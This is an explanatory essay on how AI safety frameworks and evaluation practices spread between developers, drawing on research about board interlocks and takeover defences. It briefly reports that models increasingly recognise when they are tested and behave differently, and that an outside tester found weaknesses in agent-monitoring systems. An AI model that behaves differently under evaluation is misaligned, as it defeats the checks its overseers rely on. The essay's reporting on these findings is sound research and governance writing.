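# How Safety Practices Spread or Stall Between AI Developers: Boards, Investors, Staff, Evaluators and Chief Executives

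## Safety practices, the ties between developers, and how to tell copying from coincidence

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted a set of largely voluntary safety practices. They test new models for dangerous abilities, publish policies on what they will do if they find any, and let some outsiders check the work. Several of these practices appeared at one company and then at its rivals, and several companies have since loosened similar promises. Sociologists say a practice diffuses when it spreads through a population of organisations and earlier adoptions make later ones more likely. If AI safety practices diffuse through directors, investors or departing engineers, a few well-placed people can change the whole industry, but those people matter much less if companies are only reacting to the same laws and scares.

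A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. No official list exists. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies chosen by their models' rank on a public leaderboard, their continued investment and their region. They are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, xAI, the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Mistral of France. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are on both lists. METR's other seven are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA.

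### The practices

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI promises to hold such a model back until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls promises of this kind if-then commitments. The frameworks are similar but not uniform. In METR's comparison, all twelve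 describe safeguards on deployment, nine contain capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Developers use dangerous capability evaluations to determine which side of a threshold a model is on. An evaluation may be a set of expert questions, a simulated hacking task, or a trial comparing how far people get with and without the model's help. These tests have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report released with a new model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards.

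In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer run or check some of the testing. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Outside testers can get access to much more than a finished model. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

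### Announcing, carrying out, abandoning

A company can announce a practice, carry it out or abandon it, and each of these can spread separately. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty have done so. METR's index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

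Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it. Ceremonial adoption means taking on a practice in name while daily work stays the same. The idea comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in the 1970s that organisations display formal structures to outsiders but keep them somewhat separate from what they actually do. Ceremonial adoption is hard to detect in AI companies because outsiders mostly see documents, and the documents give companies a lot of discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies attach phrases like "as appropriate" even to decisions as large as pausing development, which makes their commitments hard to break.

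*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found some measurable evidence of something close to ceremonial adoption. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and checked each change in a commitment against the developer's own account of the revision. Of the 392 material changes that came with an account, 64% could not be properly identified from it. The figure fell to 30% on a lenient standard that gives credit for naming the general class of commitment that changed. Weakenings went unidentified more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). One would expect this if companies publicize what they add more than what they loosen, though Zhu declines to infer intent. The coding relied heavily on language models, with no second human coder. A bigger limitation here is that Zhu compared only documents, which cannot show whether anybody runs the tests.

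Following safety processes faithfully may not be enough either. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) use the *Challenger* launch, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure. They argue that this happens because people take each uneventful launch as proof that the last decision was sound. They chose three disasters with unusually full records, so their cases show how such drift works but not how common it is.

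Counting only the safety commitments that developers adopt would miss much of the change, because developers also abandon commitments, either by quietly editing them or by openly withdrawing them. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it into another document. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them have made the pledge conditional on what competitors do.

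### What a tie can carry

Five kinds of tie connect the developers. A shared director, or board interlock, sits on the boards of two companies. Duties of confidentiality limit how much detail the director can pass on, so the easiest thing to share is probably a general sense of what a responsible board does. The director also has a vote. A shared investor is a fund or company that owns part of two competing developers. Its influence comes from its money. It can press both developers to adopt a policy, or ask why one has dropped it, but it is unlikely to know how to run a biology evaluation.

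An employee who has built a test at one company can build it again at the next, including the parts that nobody wrote down. A broker is a person or organization outside the developers that carries a practice from one to another. METR is an obvious candidate because it has worked with five developers, and an evaluator can bring the same methods and vocabulary to each one. Chief executives who talk to each other mainly learn about each other's intentions. This matters most for conditional commitments, where each side wants some assurance about the other before it acts.

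In organisation theory, DiMaggio and Powell (1983), as *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises them, distinguished three ways organisations come to resemble one another: rules and dependence, imitation under uncertainty, and the norms of a profession. Pressure from an investor is a case of dependence, and engineers with a common training bring professional norms. Imitation probably has unusually wide scope in AI because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, industry practice becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists. Bad practices can spread this way too, without a director or investor being involved. Several developers judge a model's risk against what competitors have already released, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole group weaken its standards together.

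The frameworks are also public, so any developer can read all twelve. Yet companies have not adopted most of one another's best ideas. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the strongest existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, against a median of 18%. Companies are plainly not held back by a lack of access to the text. A tie that carried only this information would add little, so if ties matter, they more likely matter through pressure, skill or a changed sense of what is normal.

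### Three explanations for the same behaviour

When two developers with ties to each other adopt the same practice, one may have influenced the other, both may have responded to the same outside event or law, or they may have formed the tie because they were already alike, a tendency that network researchers call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate the problem in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* with two friends who jump off a bridge. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because the bridge is falling down under both of them, or because a shared taste for thrills made them friends. Restraining Joey helps to keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influenced him.

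Shalizi and Thomas also prove that data on ties and behaviour alone cannot separate influence from hidden similarity. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about Joey's hidden traits. Because similar people become friends, Joey's traits are evidence about Ian's, and Ian's traits drive what Ian does next. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Ian ignores Joey, and taking Ian's own past behaviour into account does not remove the link. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure the trait that produced the friendship or the trait that produces the behaviour. They write that whether this is possible depends on "subject-matter knowledge rather than statistical techniques".

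Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of shared traits. In one of the paper's simulations, people copied the choices of random neighbours in a network where similar people had become friends. Over time, people's choices became correlated with their traits, although the traits had no effect on the choices. An observer could similarly attribute a cluster of cautious policies to the companies' character when the companies had copied others they had ties to.

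An invented case shows how evidence can help tell copying from coincidence. In March, a developer named Arden promises outside testers twenty days with every new model before release. In July, Bexley, which shares a director with Arden, makes the same promise. Corby, which doesn't share the director and has little else in common with them, does not. The shared director could explain the difference. The table adds a fourth company, Denby, which has similar founders and a similar outlook to Arden and Bexley but no tie to either.

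| Trace | Arden influenced Bexley through the director | Both answered the same law | Arden and Bexley were alike from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Bexley starts drafting after the director describes Arden's policy | Both start drafting after the law appears | Bexley's draft is older than the tie |
| Wording | Bexley repeats an odd exception that makes sense only for Arden's products | Both repeat phrases from the law | Similar aims in different words |
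| Who moved and who did not | Denby stays put | Corby and Denby move too, if the law covers them | Denby moves, Corby does not |

The order in which developers adopt a policy can rule out influence, since Bexley cannot have copied a policy that did not yet exist, but it is weak evidence that influence occurred. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students in a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the gym and the grocery store. One gains weight at once and the other months later. This looks like contagion, but the students differ only in how long they took to respond to the same change. Bexley's four-month delay might likewise be due to slower lawyers.

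An oddity of wording that appears in both policies is strong evidence of copying, but it doesn't show who passed it on, because Arden's policy was public. Two developers can also share wording because both took it from a third source. Zhu found that a passage in Anthropic's separate compliance framework, promising a justified changelog within thirty days of a material update, follows California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act almost word for word, so a rival could have the same sentence without ever having looked at Anthropic's. METR's excerpts show that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe one of their weapons thresholds in terms of people with a "basic" technical background. One may have copied the other, or both may have picked up the term from the experts they consulted.

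Denby is the most useful company in the example because it shows the similarity without the tie. Real cases seldom include such a company. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models after tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Their models had reached similar abilities at about the same time, which may be enough to explain the timing. Influence at an earlier stage, when the companies wrote their frameworks, could still partly explain why all three treated such a result as a reason to act.

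### Too few companies for statistics

Research on how corporate boards spread takeover defences covered hundreds of companies, so it could compare many tied firms with similar untied ones. With only about a dozen AI developers, very few such comparisons are possible. For some practices there are none. All twelve frameworks describe deployment safeguards, for example, so there is no company with a framework but without this practice to compare against.

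Twelve companies do make 66 pairs, which sounds like more data. But the pairs overlap, and the companies watch one another. Ogburn expresses the loss of information as an effective sample size. For *n* observations, each with variance σ²,

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + *b*/σ²),

where *b* is the sum of the covariances between every observation and every other, divided by *n*. Take a correlation of 0.3 between any two of the twelve developers, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then *b*/σ² is 11 × 0.3 = 3.3, and the twelve are worth 12/4.3, or fewer than three independent companies. Five hundred corporations that each had the same correlation with just ten others would still be worth 125.

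Zhu ran into the problem when comparing two ways developers explain revisions. When they used narrative prose, 70% of the changes went unidentified, compared with 61% when they gave an itemised list. These percentages cover hundreds of changes, but the changes come from only eight pairs of versions, three with narrative accounts and five with itemised ones. Zhu calculated how often a difference this large would appear if the "narrative" and "itemised" labels were assigned to the pairs at random. There are 56 ways to assign them, so even the clearest possible difference would have had a probability of at least 1 in 56, or about 2%. The actual probability was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

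Researchers therefore have to rely more on documents and testimony, such as dated drafts, board minutes, court evidence and the recollections of people who were present. One memo in which the shared director recommends Arden's policy to Bexley would be stronger evidence than a regression on twelve companies. But people tend to describe their own part in events favorably, and companies decide what to disclose; the Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot independently verify what they say. Published documents can also change. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same address or version label, and had to recover fourteen documents from the Internet Archive. xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu examined, so an outsider can establish what changed in its framework, and roughly when, but has to look elsewhere for the reason.

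## How board ties spread takeover defences among American corporations

The best evidence that shared directors carry practices between companies comes from the American takeover wave of the 1980s. Bidders bought hundreds of large corporations, often against management's wishes, and boards responded by adopting new defences. Hundreds of companies faced the same choice within a few years, and board membership was public.

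### Pills and parachutes

When a buyer acquires more than a set portion of a company without the board's consent, a poison pill lets every other shareholder buy new shares at a steep discount. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $100 each and a bidder buys 20 of them. The pill lets the other shareholders buy one new share for $50 for each of the 80 they hold. If they all do, the company has 180 shares and is worth its original $10,000 plus $4,000 from the new shares, or about $78 a share. The bidder's stake falls from 20% to 11% of the company and loses more than a fifth of its value. Bidders almost never trigger the pill and instead negotiate with the board, which can cancel it.

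A board can usually adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote, so a director who has already faced that decision at another company has a direct say in whether to adopt one.

A golden parachute is a contract that promises an executive a large payment if they lose their job in a takeover. Defenders argue that it makes executives less likely to fight a bid that would be good for shareholders, while critics say executives use it to reward themselves. People disagree about poison pills for similar reasons, since a board can use its veto over bids to get shareholders a better price or to keep poor managers in their jobs.

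### Counting ties to earlier adopters

The sociologist Gerald Davis published the classic study of the pill, *Agents Without Principles?*, in 1991. It covers Fortune 500 firms from July 1984 to August 1989. Davis looked at how many other boards each company shared a director with, and how many of those had already adopted a pill. He used event history analysis, which follows each company until it adopts a pill or the study ends. This method estimates an adoption rate, roughly the chance that a company without a pill will adopt one in the next short period.

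The number of ties to earlier adopters was the best predictor of adoption, according to Johan Chu and Davis's later summary of the result in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (2016). A company tied to one earlier adopter adopted at a rate about 60% higher than a company tied to none. Three ties more than doubled the rate, and six multiplied it by about 2.5. Beyond six, the effect declined.

The model behind these figures multiplies a baseline rate by a term that depends on the company's ties:

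*r*(*t*) = *r*₀(*t*) × exp( *a* ln(*I* + 1) + *b* ln(*T* + 1) − *c* [ln(*T* + 1)]² )

Here *r*₀(*t*) is the baseline rate at time *t*, *I* is the number of companies with which the company shares a director, and *T* is the number of those that have already adopted. Because of the logarithms, a tenth tie adds less than a first. The squared term eventually bends the curve downward. Each adoption raises *T* for the companies connected to the adopter, which raises their rates, and this feedback makes the process diffusion.

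One of Davis's models has the coefficients *a* = 0.2094, *b* = 0.643 and *c* = 0.1689. Suppose two companies each share directors with eight others. None of the first company's eight has a poison pill, and three of the second company's do. The *a* term is the same for both companies, so it cancels. For the second company, ln(3 + 1) is 1.386, and the rest of the exponent is 0.643 × 1.386 − 0.1689 × 1.386², or about 0.567. Since exp(0.567) is 1.76, the second company's adoption rate is 76% higher. If the first company had a 4% chance of adopting in any quarter (an invented figure), the second would have a 7% chance. Over five years at those rates, the chance of adopting would be 56% for the first company and 77% for the second.

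This is less than the doubling that Chu and Davis quote for three ties. The gap depends partly on the comparison used, because a company with three ties to adopters also has at least three ties in total, and well-connected companies adopted faster anyway. The table shows both comparisons, calculated from the published coefficients. The middle column assumes that all of the company's ties are to adopters.

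| Ties to earlier adopters | Rate relative to an equally connected company with no ties to adopters | Rate relative to a company with no ties at all | Chu and Davis's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.66 | about 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 2.36 | more than 2 |
| 6 | 1.84 | 2.77 | about 2.5 |

The lower figures are the better guide to what the adopters themselves contributed. Among equally connected companies, ties to adopters raised the rate by roughly 40% to 85%, which is still a large effect for something as incidental as who else a director works for. (Chu and Davis print the last term of the formula slightly differently, as the logarithm of *T*² + 1. On that version the effect never peaks. Davis squared the logarithm, and the curve then peaks just below six ties, as reported.)

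A baseline rate that changes from quarter to quarter, like the one Chu and Davis used when they reconstructed the results, accounts for rival explanations that involve news reaching every company at once. In November 1985, for example, the Supreme Court of Delaware, the state where many large companies are incorporated, upheld a poison pill, which made adopting one less legally risky. The baseline cannot account for a threat that fell mainly on one cluster of connected companies, such as a run of hostile bids in a single industry.

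### Why parachutes spread differently

Davis and Henrich Greve compared the two defences in *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997). Pills spread quickly from board to board, while parachutes spread slowly between companies that were near each other. This difference is evidence that shared directors did not simply make companies more alike.

Davis and Greve explain the difference between how poison pills and golden parachutes spread by visibility, legitimacy and local ties. A pill was a conspicuous act by the board itself. Directors could defend it to one another as a way to bargain with bidders on the shareholders' behalf, so they could recommend it at another company without embarrassment. A parachute was less visible and harder to defend, because it paid the executives who wanted it. Executives were more likely to follow companies in their own area, where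 they could see what their peers considered acceptable.

Legitimacy may not explain all of the difference in speed. Chu and Davis point out that a practice can spread faster through a dense network of shared directors than through sparse geographic networks. But density cannot explain why parachutes did not also spread through shared directors, since the same directors sat on the same boards throughout and passed on one defence much more readily than the other. Predicting what will spread therefore requires knowing what directors are willing to be seen recommending, as well as which boards share directors.

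### What changes along the way

Counting adopters also hides differences in what they adopted, such as how many executives a golden parachute covered and how much it paid. In *How Golden Parachutes Unfolded* (2012), Peer Fiss, Mark Kennedy and Davis examined the contracts and found that the practice changed as it spread.

Limits on how many boards a director may join show the same thing on a smaller scale. In 2004, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises large investors on how to vote, began recommending that they withhold votes from directors who sat on more than six boards. Companies also set their own limits, which had been almost unheard of before 2001. In the policies that Chu and Davis quote, Bank of America allows six boards including its own, General Motors allows five but lets its board make exceptions, and Altria allows four. A study that recorded only whether a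 company had a limit would count these as three identical adoptions, even though a director with six seats could serve at Bank of America but not at Altria.

Poison pills and golden parachutes protect executives, but chief executives who sit on other companies' boards can also spread reforms that limit executives. *Defections from the Inner Circle* (1997), by James Westphal and Edward Zajac, found that chief executives whose own boards had become more independent of them went on to support similar changes at companies where they were directors. The "inner circle" is the sociologist Michael Useem's name for the small group of well-connected people who sat on many boards at once. Many were chief executives who served as outside directors of one another's companies, and each had an obvious reason to leave the others alone. Once they no longer benefited from this mutual deference, they had less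 reason to extend it to others.

Serving on a board together may affect executives' outlook as well as their companies' policies. Chu and Davis describe a study by Val Burris of executives' political donations in 1980. The share of donations going to Republicans differed by an average of 34 percentage points between any two executives, but by 24 points between two who sat on the same board. Sharing a board predicted similar donations much better than working in the same industry or state. But people with similar politics may also invite one another onto boards, and the same doubt applies to the studies of takeover defences.

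### Did like-minded companies choose the same directors?

Homophily could produce the same pattern, since a company that already wants a pill may recruit a director who has seen one adopted.

A single example can't show whether a shared director spread a practice from one company to another. Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, gives the example of Bill Campbell, who sat on the boards of both Intuit and Apple. Intuit paid its first cash dividend in late 2011, and Apple resumed dividends a few quarters later after a 17-year break. Campbell may have carried the idea, or the two companies may have reached the same decision separately. In Shi's data, dividend increases also jumped across the market at the end of 2012 because companies expected taxes on dividends to rise in January. Companies with a shared director would have looked as if they were copying each other in those months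 even if the director had played no part.

Researchers need an event that changes one company's practices, or ends its board tie to another company, for reasons unrelated to what the other company wants. Two studies have found such events.

A universal demand law makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf, because they must first demand that the board take up the case. American states adopted these laws at different times, and companies incorporated in those states then tended to adopt more protections for managers. *Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices* uses these changes to study companies that shared a director with an affected company but were incorporated in states where the law had not changed. It counts only ties that existed before the law passed, so nobody could have formed them in response to it.

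Companies in other states also adopted more protections. The researchers measured this with the entrenchment index, which counts up to six provisions that shield managers from shareholders. When the laws raised the index by one point at the companies that shared directors with a company in another state, that company's own index rose by 0.333 points. Most of the effect came from poison pills and classified boards, where only some directors face election each year, so a bidder may need two elections to win control. Golden parachutes are also in the index but contributed less, which fits Davis and Greve's finding that parachutes did not spread from board to board as pills did.

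Ties formed before the law can still connect companies that are alike in other ways. Two companies that share a director might also share a law firm, whose lawyers could have recommended the pill to both. Some of the study's other findings make this explanation less likely. The effect was strongest when the shared director sat on the governance committee, which is hard to explain if the director was irrelevant. It was weaker at companies whose directors had experience of takeover attempts and presumably had less to learn. Directors had more influence if they came from companies that had few protections before the law, where they would have seen the largest changes.

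The reason directors passed the practices on is less clear. They may have learned how the defences worked and thought them useful. Marcus also suggests they may have been looking after their careers, since a reputation for friendliness to management is valuable where managers help choose directors. Companies covered by the new laws did become more likely to recruit directors from companies with management-friendly rules. If careers were the main motive, the spread of a practice would be weak evidence that experienced people thought it worked.

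In 2023, 69% of S&P 500 companies required directors to retire at a fixed age, most often 70, 72 or 75. When a director who sits on two companies' boards reaches that age, the tie between the companies often ends, and the timing has nothing to do with either company's plans. If the director was causing the two companies to act alike, they should act less alike afterwards.

Companies sometimes relax their retirement rules to keep someone they want. In 2021, Boeing raised its retirement age from 65 to 70 so that its chief executive could stay. Shi therefore ignored each company's own limit and checked only whether the director had reached 72. Reaching that age reduced the probability that the tie was still in place by 9.5 percentage points. The data cover 39,951 pairs of companies between 1994 and 2023, in periods when they shared, or had previously shared, a single director.

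Shi studied financial decisions rather than governance rules. If one company in a pair took an action and the other did the same within four years, Shi counted the second company as mirroring the first. Board ties had a statistically detectable effect on four of the eight actions.

| Action | Estimated effect of a tie on mirroring, per quarter | Average rate across all pairs | Significance level |
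|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a dividend | +0.27 points | 0.05% | 1% |
| Raising a dividend by at least 20% | +1.01 points | 0.6% | 10% |
| Selling new shares | +0.64 points | 0.7% | 10% |
| Splitting shares into smaller ones | +1.07 points | 0.2% | 1% |

Some of these estimates are too large to be the average effect of a tie. About half of the observations come from periods when the tie was active. If pairs mirrored the start of a dividend in 0.05% of all quarters, then pairs with an active tie did so in at most about 0.1%, even if the others never did, so the average effect cannot be 0.27 percentage points. The same calculation rules out an average effect of 1.07 points for share splits. The method measures the effect only for pairs whose tie ended because the director reached 72, and Shi finds that long-serving directors have more influence than others. The estimates may therefore be right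 for those pairs, but they should not be applied to shared directors in general.

Shi also tested whether different retirement ages gave consistent results. For sales of new shares, the results were inconsistent in every combination of ages, and for share splits they were inconsistent whenever the calculation included age 75. The result for starting a dividend was consistent in every version of the test, so it is the most convincing of the four. Losing an experienced director might change a company's decisions regardless of any tie, so Shi also checked pairs whose tie had already ended. In those pairs, the director's passing 72 made no difference.

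A simple before-and-after comparison of the same pairs would have missed all of this, because it showed either no effect or slightly less mirroring while a tie was active. Shi argues that companies with similar strategies act alike anyway and have less need of a shared director. This is possible, but the comparison already removes anything permanent about a pair, so the similarity would have to vary over time. In any case, hidden similarity can conceal influence as well as exaggerate it.

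The two studies agree that directors can influence companies but differ on which directors do. Marcus and his colleagues found that companies with busier boards were more easily influenced, while Shi found that busy directors had less influence on others. Both could be true, since busy directors may rely on a colleague's experience and offer less of their own. Committees mattered for governance rules but hardly at all for financial decisions, perhaps because those come before the whole board.

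Shi found no clear effect on decisions to end a dividend, and the estimate was close to zero. Ties that help a practice spread may therefore not help companies abandon it. Shi's evidence is also a limited guide to the leading AI developers, because they compete directly with one another. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law of 1914, prohibits direct competitors from sharing directors, so the ties Shi studied were between companies that do not compete directly.

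### A thinner network

The network of shared directors through which the poison pill spread has since become sparser. Chu and Davis followed the boards of about 1,500 large American companies from 1997 to 2010. The average company shared directors with 7.1 others in 2000, but only 5.0 in 2010. Among S&P 500 companies, the average distance from one board to another rose from 3.2 steps to 4.2.

The main reason is that a few extremely well-connected directors disappeared. A director on *n* boards creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties between companies, so ties increase much faster than seats. Vernon Jordan, a lawyer and civil rights leader who sat on nine of these boards in 2000, created 36 ties, as many as 36 directors with two seats each. Seventeen people sat on six or more of the boards in 2000, and nobody did in 2010.

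Boards stopped seeking out directors who already held several seats. In 1997 a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely as a director with one seat to gain another in the following year. By 2009 the busier director was only two-thirds as likely. Most of the change came between 2002 and 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when investors began to see a director with many seats as overworked rather than distinguished. Companies facing shareholder proposals used to respond by hiring well-connected directors, but by 2009 they were avoiding them.

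In Shi's larger sample of public companies, the share of directors with more than one board seat rose from about 10% to 15% between 1994 and 2023. This is compatible with the loss of short routes across the whole network, because replacing a few directors who hold eight seats with many who hold two can still leave companies further apart. Pairs of companies that share a director remain common.

To see how this would affect the spread of a practice like the pill, Chu and Davis ran Davis's old model a thousand times on each network. They set the baseline rate so that the simulated pill spread through the 1982 network as the real one had. After five simulated years, 62% of companies in the 1982 network had adopted it, compared with 50% in the 2010 network with the same baseline rate and influence per tie. The networks differed much more in how companies came to adopt. Halfway through the period,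 two-thirds of the companies adopting a pill in the 1982 network had ties to three or more earlier adopters, compared with only a quarter in the 2010 network.

Chu and Davis conclude that ties to several earlier adopters can no longer explain how practices spread, and that any rapid spread must now happen in some other way. The simulation supports a slightly narrower claim. It assumes that each tie has the same influence as in the 1980s, so it cannot show whether directors have become more or less persuasive. Half the companies in it still adopt, largely because of the baseline rate, which represents everything other than ties. Shi's results also suggest that a single shared director can still matter. But directors no longer seem to hear about the same new practice from three or four fellow directors within a year or two.

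Other routes have become more important. ISS's voting advice reached every listed company without passing through a shared director. *Can corporate leaders work together to rebuff activists?* (2017), in Work in Progress, a sociology blog, reports that well-connected companies could once rely on their networks to resist activist shareholders, but lost this protection as the network broke up. Activists have since removed chief executives and won reforms that favour shareholders. The scandals that made boards wary of busy directors probably also made investors more assertive, so the network's breakup may not fully explain the activists' success. Still, companies can clearly adopt the same practice because the same outsiders are pressing all of them.

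The law professors Michal Barzuza and Quinn Curtis found in *Board Interlocks and Corporate Governance* that both good and bad practices spread through shared directors. This makes it hard to say whether the decline of the network of shared directors is good or bad for corporate governance. A company that appoints a well-connected director in the hope of improving its governance should look closely at how that director's other companies are run.

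## How responsible scaling policies reached a dozen companies

The idea of a safety framework came to AI developers from outside, much as ISS's voting advice came to corporate boards. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who had spent years directing grants for research on AI risk, worked with METR to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. Karnofsky has since described three aims. The first was to get protections built sooner, since a company that had publicly called a model unsafe to train without them would hurry to build them, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to have several companies try out safety practices, which would make it easier for lawmakers to require them. The third was to help people agree on how dangerous the models were by testing them regularly. By his account, a voluntary halt to AI development was never a main aim. But he said this in February 2026, while defending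 Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally, and some people who had followed the policy for years remembered a firmer promise.

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, write that Anthropic developed it with METR, which published a general proposal later that month. According to METR's history of the practice, METR introduced the concept and Anthropic's policy was a pilot of it, although the publication dates alone would suggest that METR had copied Anthropic.

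Karnofsky later pointed out that companies could make if-then commitments without first agreeing on whether the danger was near. This made frameworks easy to adopt. A company that thought its models were years away from helping anyone build a weapon could promise to have strong safeguards in place by then, and would have to do almost nothing in the meantime.

### METR and Karnofsky as brokers

In September 2023 METR was called ARC Evals and was still a project within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano and Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, had both worked at OpenAI. METR contributed methods for testing what models can do on their own. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) credits METR with a crucial part in popularising frameworks and notes that it set out five main components for them. A company's policy staff could start from that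 list and from Anthropic's example.

Karnofsky had ties to nearly everyone involved. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research whose grantees included the Alignment Research Center. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. After working with METR to design the practice, he spent time at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, where he wrote a paper arguing for if-then commitments. About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, he began advising the company on how to carry it out, and in January 2025 he joined full-time to work mainly on the policy.

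METR and Karnofsky clearly helped bring the practice to Anthropic, but Anthropic may not have needed persuading. Its founders had left OpenAI to build a company around safety, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Because Anthropic had similar views and personal ties to these brokers from the start, their influence is harder to separate there than at any other company from what would have happened anyway. The later adopters are a better test of that influence, because most had much weaker links to this circle.

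### Did governments set the dates?

The table lists the twelve companies in METR's comparison in rough order of adoption. The third column shows how many of the nine common elements METR found in each framework, and the last column shows the overall score from the grading study by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | First framework | METR's elements (of 9) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | 34% |
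| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 | 20% |
| Magic | July 2024 | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 2024 | 5 | 10% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 | 21% |
| G42 | February 2025 | 9 | 24% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 4 | 8% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | Early 2025 | 5 | 16% |

Six companies published their policies in the same month because they had promised to in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Nothing in the table suggests that the practice was spreading from company to company that winter. If each company had published when a peer persuaded it to, the dates would be scattered, as they were for the poison pill.

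The deadline cannot explain the first three frameworks, which appeared before the Seoul commitments had taken effect. The first summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, may have had some influence. It took place roughly midway between the release of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's. Around then the British government proposed seven practices for what it called "responsible capability scaling". That name is so close to METR's "responsible scaling" that the government probably took the idea from METR or Anthropic. The government was now asking companies to do something that Anthropic had already done.

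The Seoul commitments followed the same if-then design, which METR and Karnofsky had promoted the year before. As Zhang and colleagues quote them, signatories had to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and explain what they would do when a model reached one. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Governments acted as brokers too, taking a practice from a few companies and asking twenty to adopt it by a fixed date. They could reach companies such as Naver and G42 that had little contact with the people who invented the practice.

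All twelve companies in the table signed the Seoul commitments, and no company that hadn't signed had published a framework by the end of 2025. This is limited evidence that signing mattered, because signing was voluntary and a company that already meant to publish had little reason not to sign. The bunching of frameworks in February 2025 is more convincing, because even companies that would have published eventually had no obvious reason besides the commitments to do so in the same few weeks.

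### What the later frameworks borrowed

METR's comparison shows that the twelve companies wrote broadly similar policies, which a common deadline alone doesn't explain. Besides the elements already mentioned, eleven frameworks describe how the company will stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which are all a thief needs to run it). All twelve include some form of accountability and describe how the company will update the policy. Nine set a schedule for testing. Seven companies promise to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

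These counts exaggerate the copying somewhat. METR first drew up the comparison in August 2024, when only a few frameworks existed, so the early adopters were bound to match it well. Any competent risk department would also include some of the elements, such as a clause on future updates, without having read Anthropic's policy. All twelve companies share only generic elements like these, and distinctive ones such as thresholds and conditions for halting are less common. Both the counts and the scores also describe the versions in force in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates those versions at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to between April and September of that year, so some of the resemblance may have come from later revisions.

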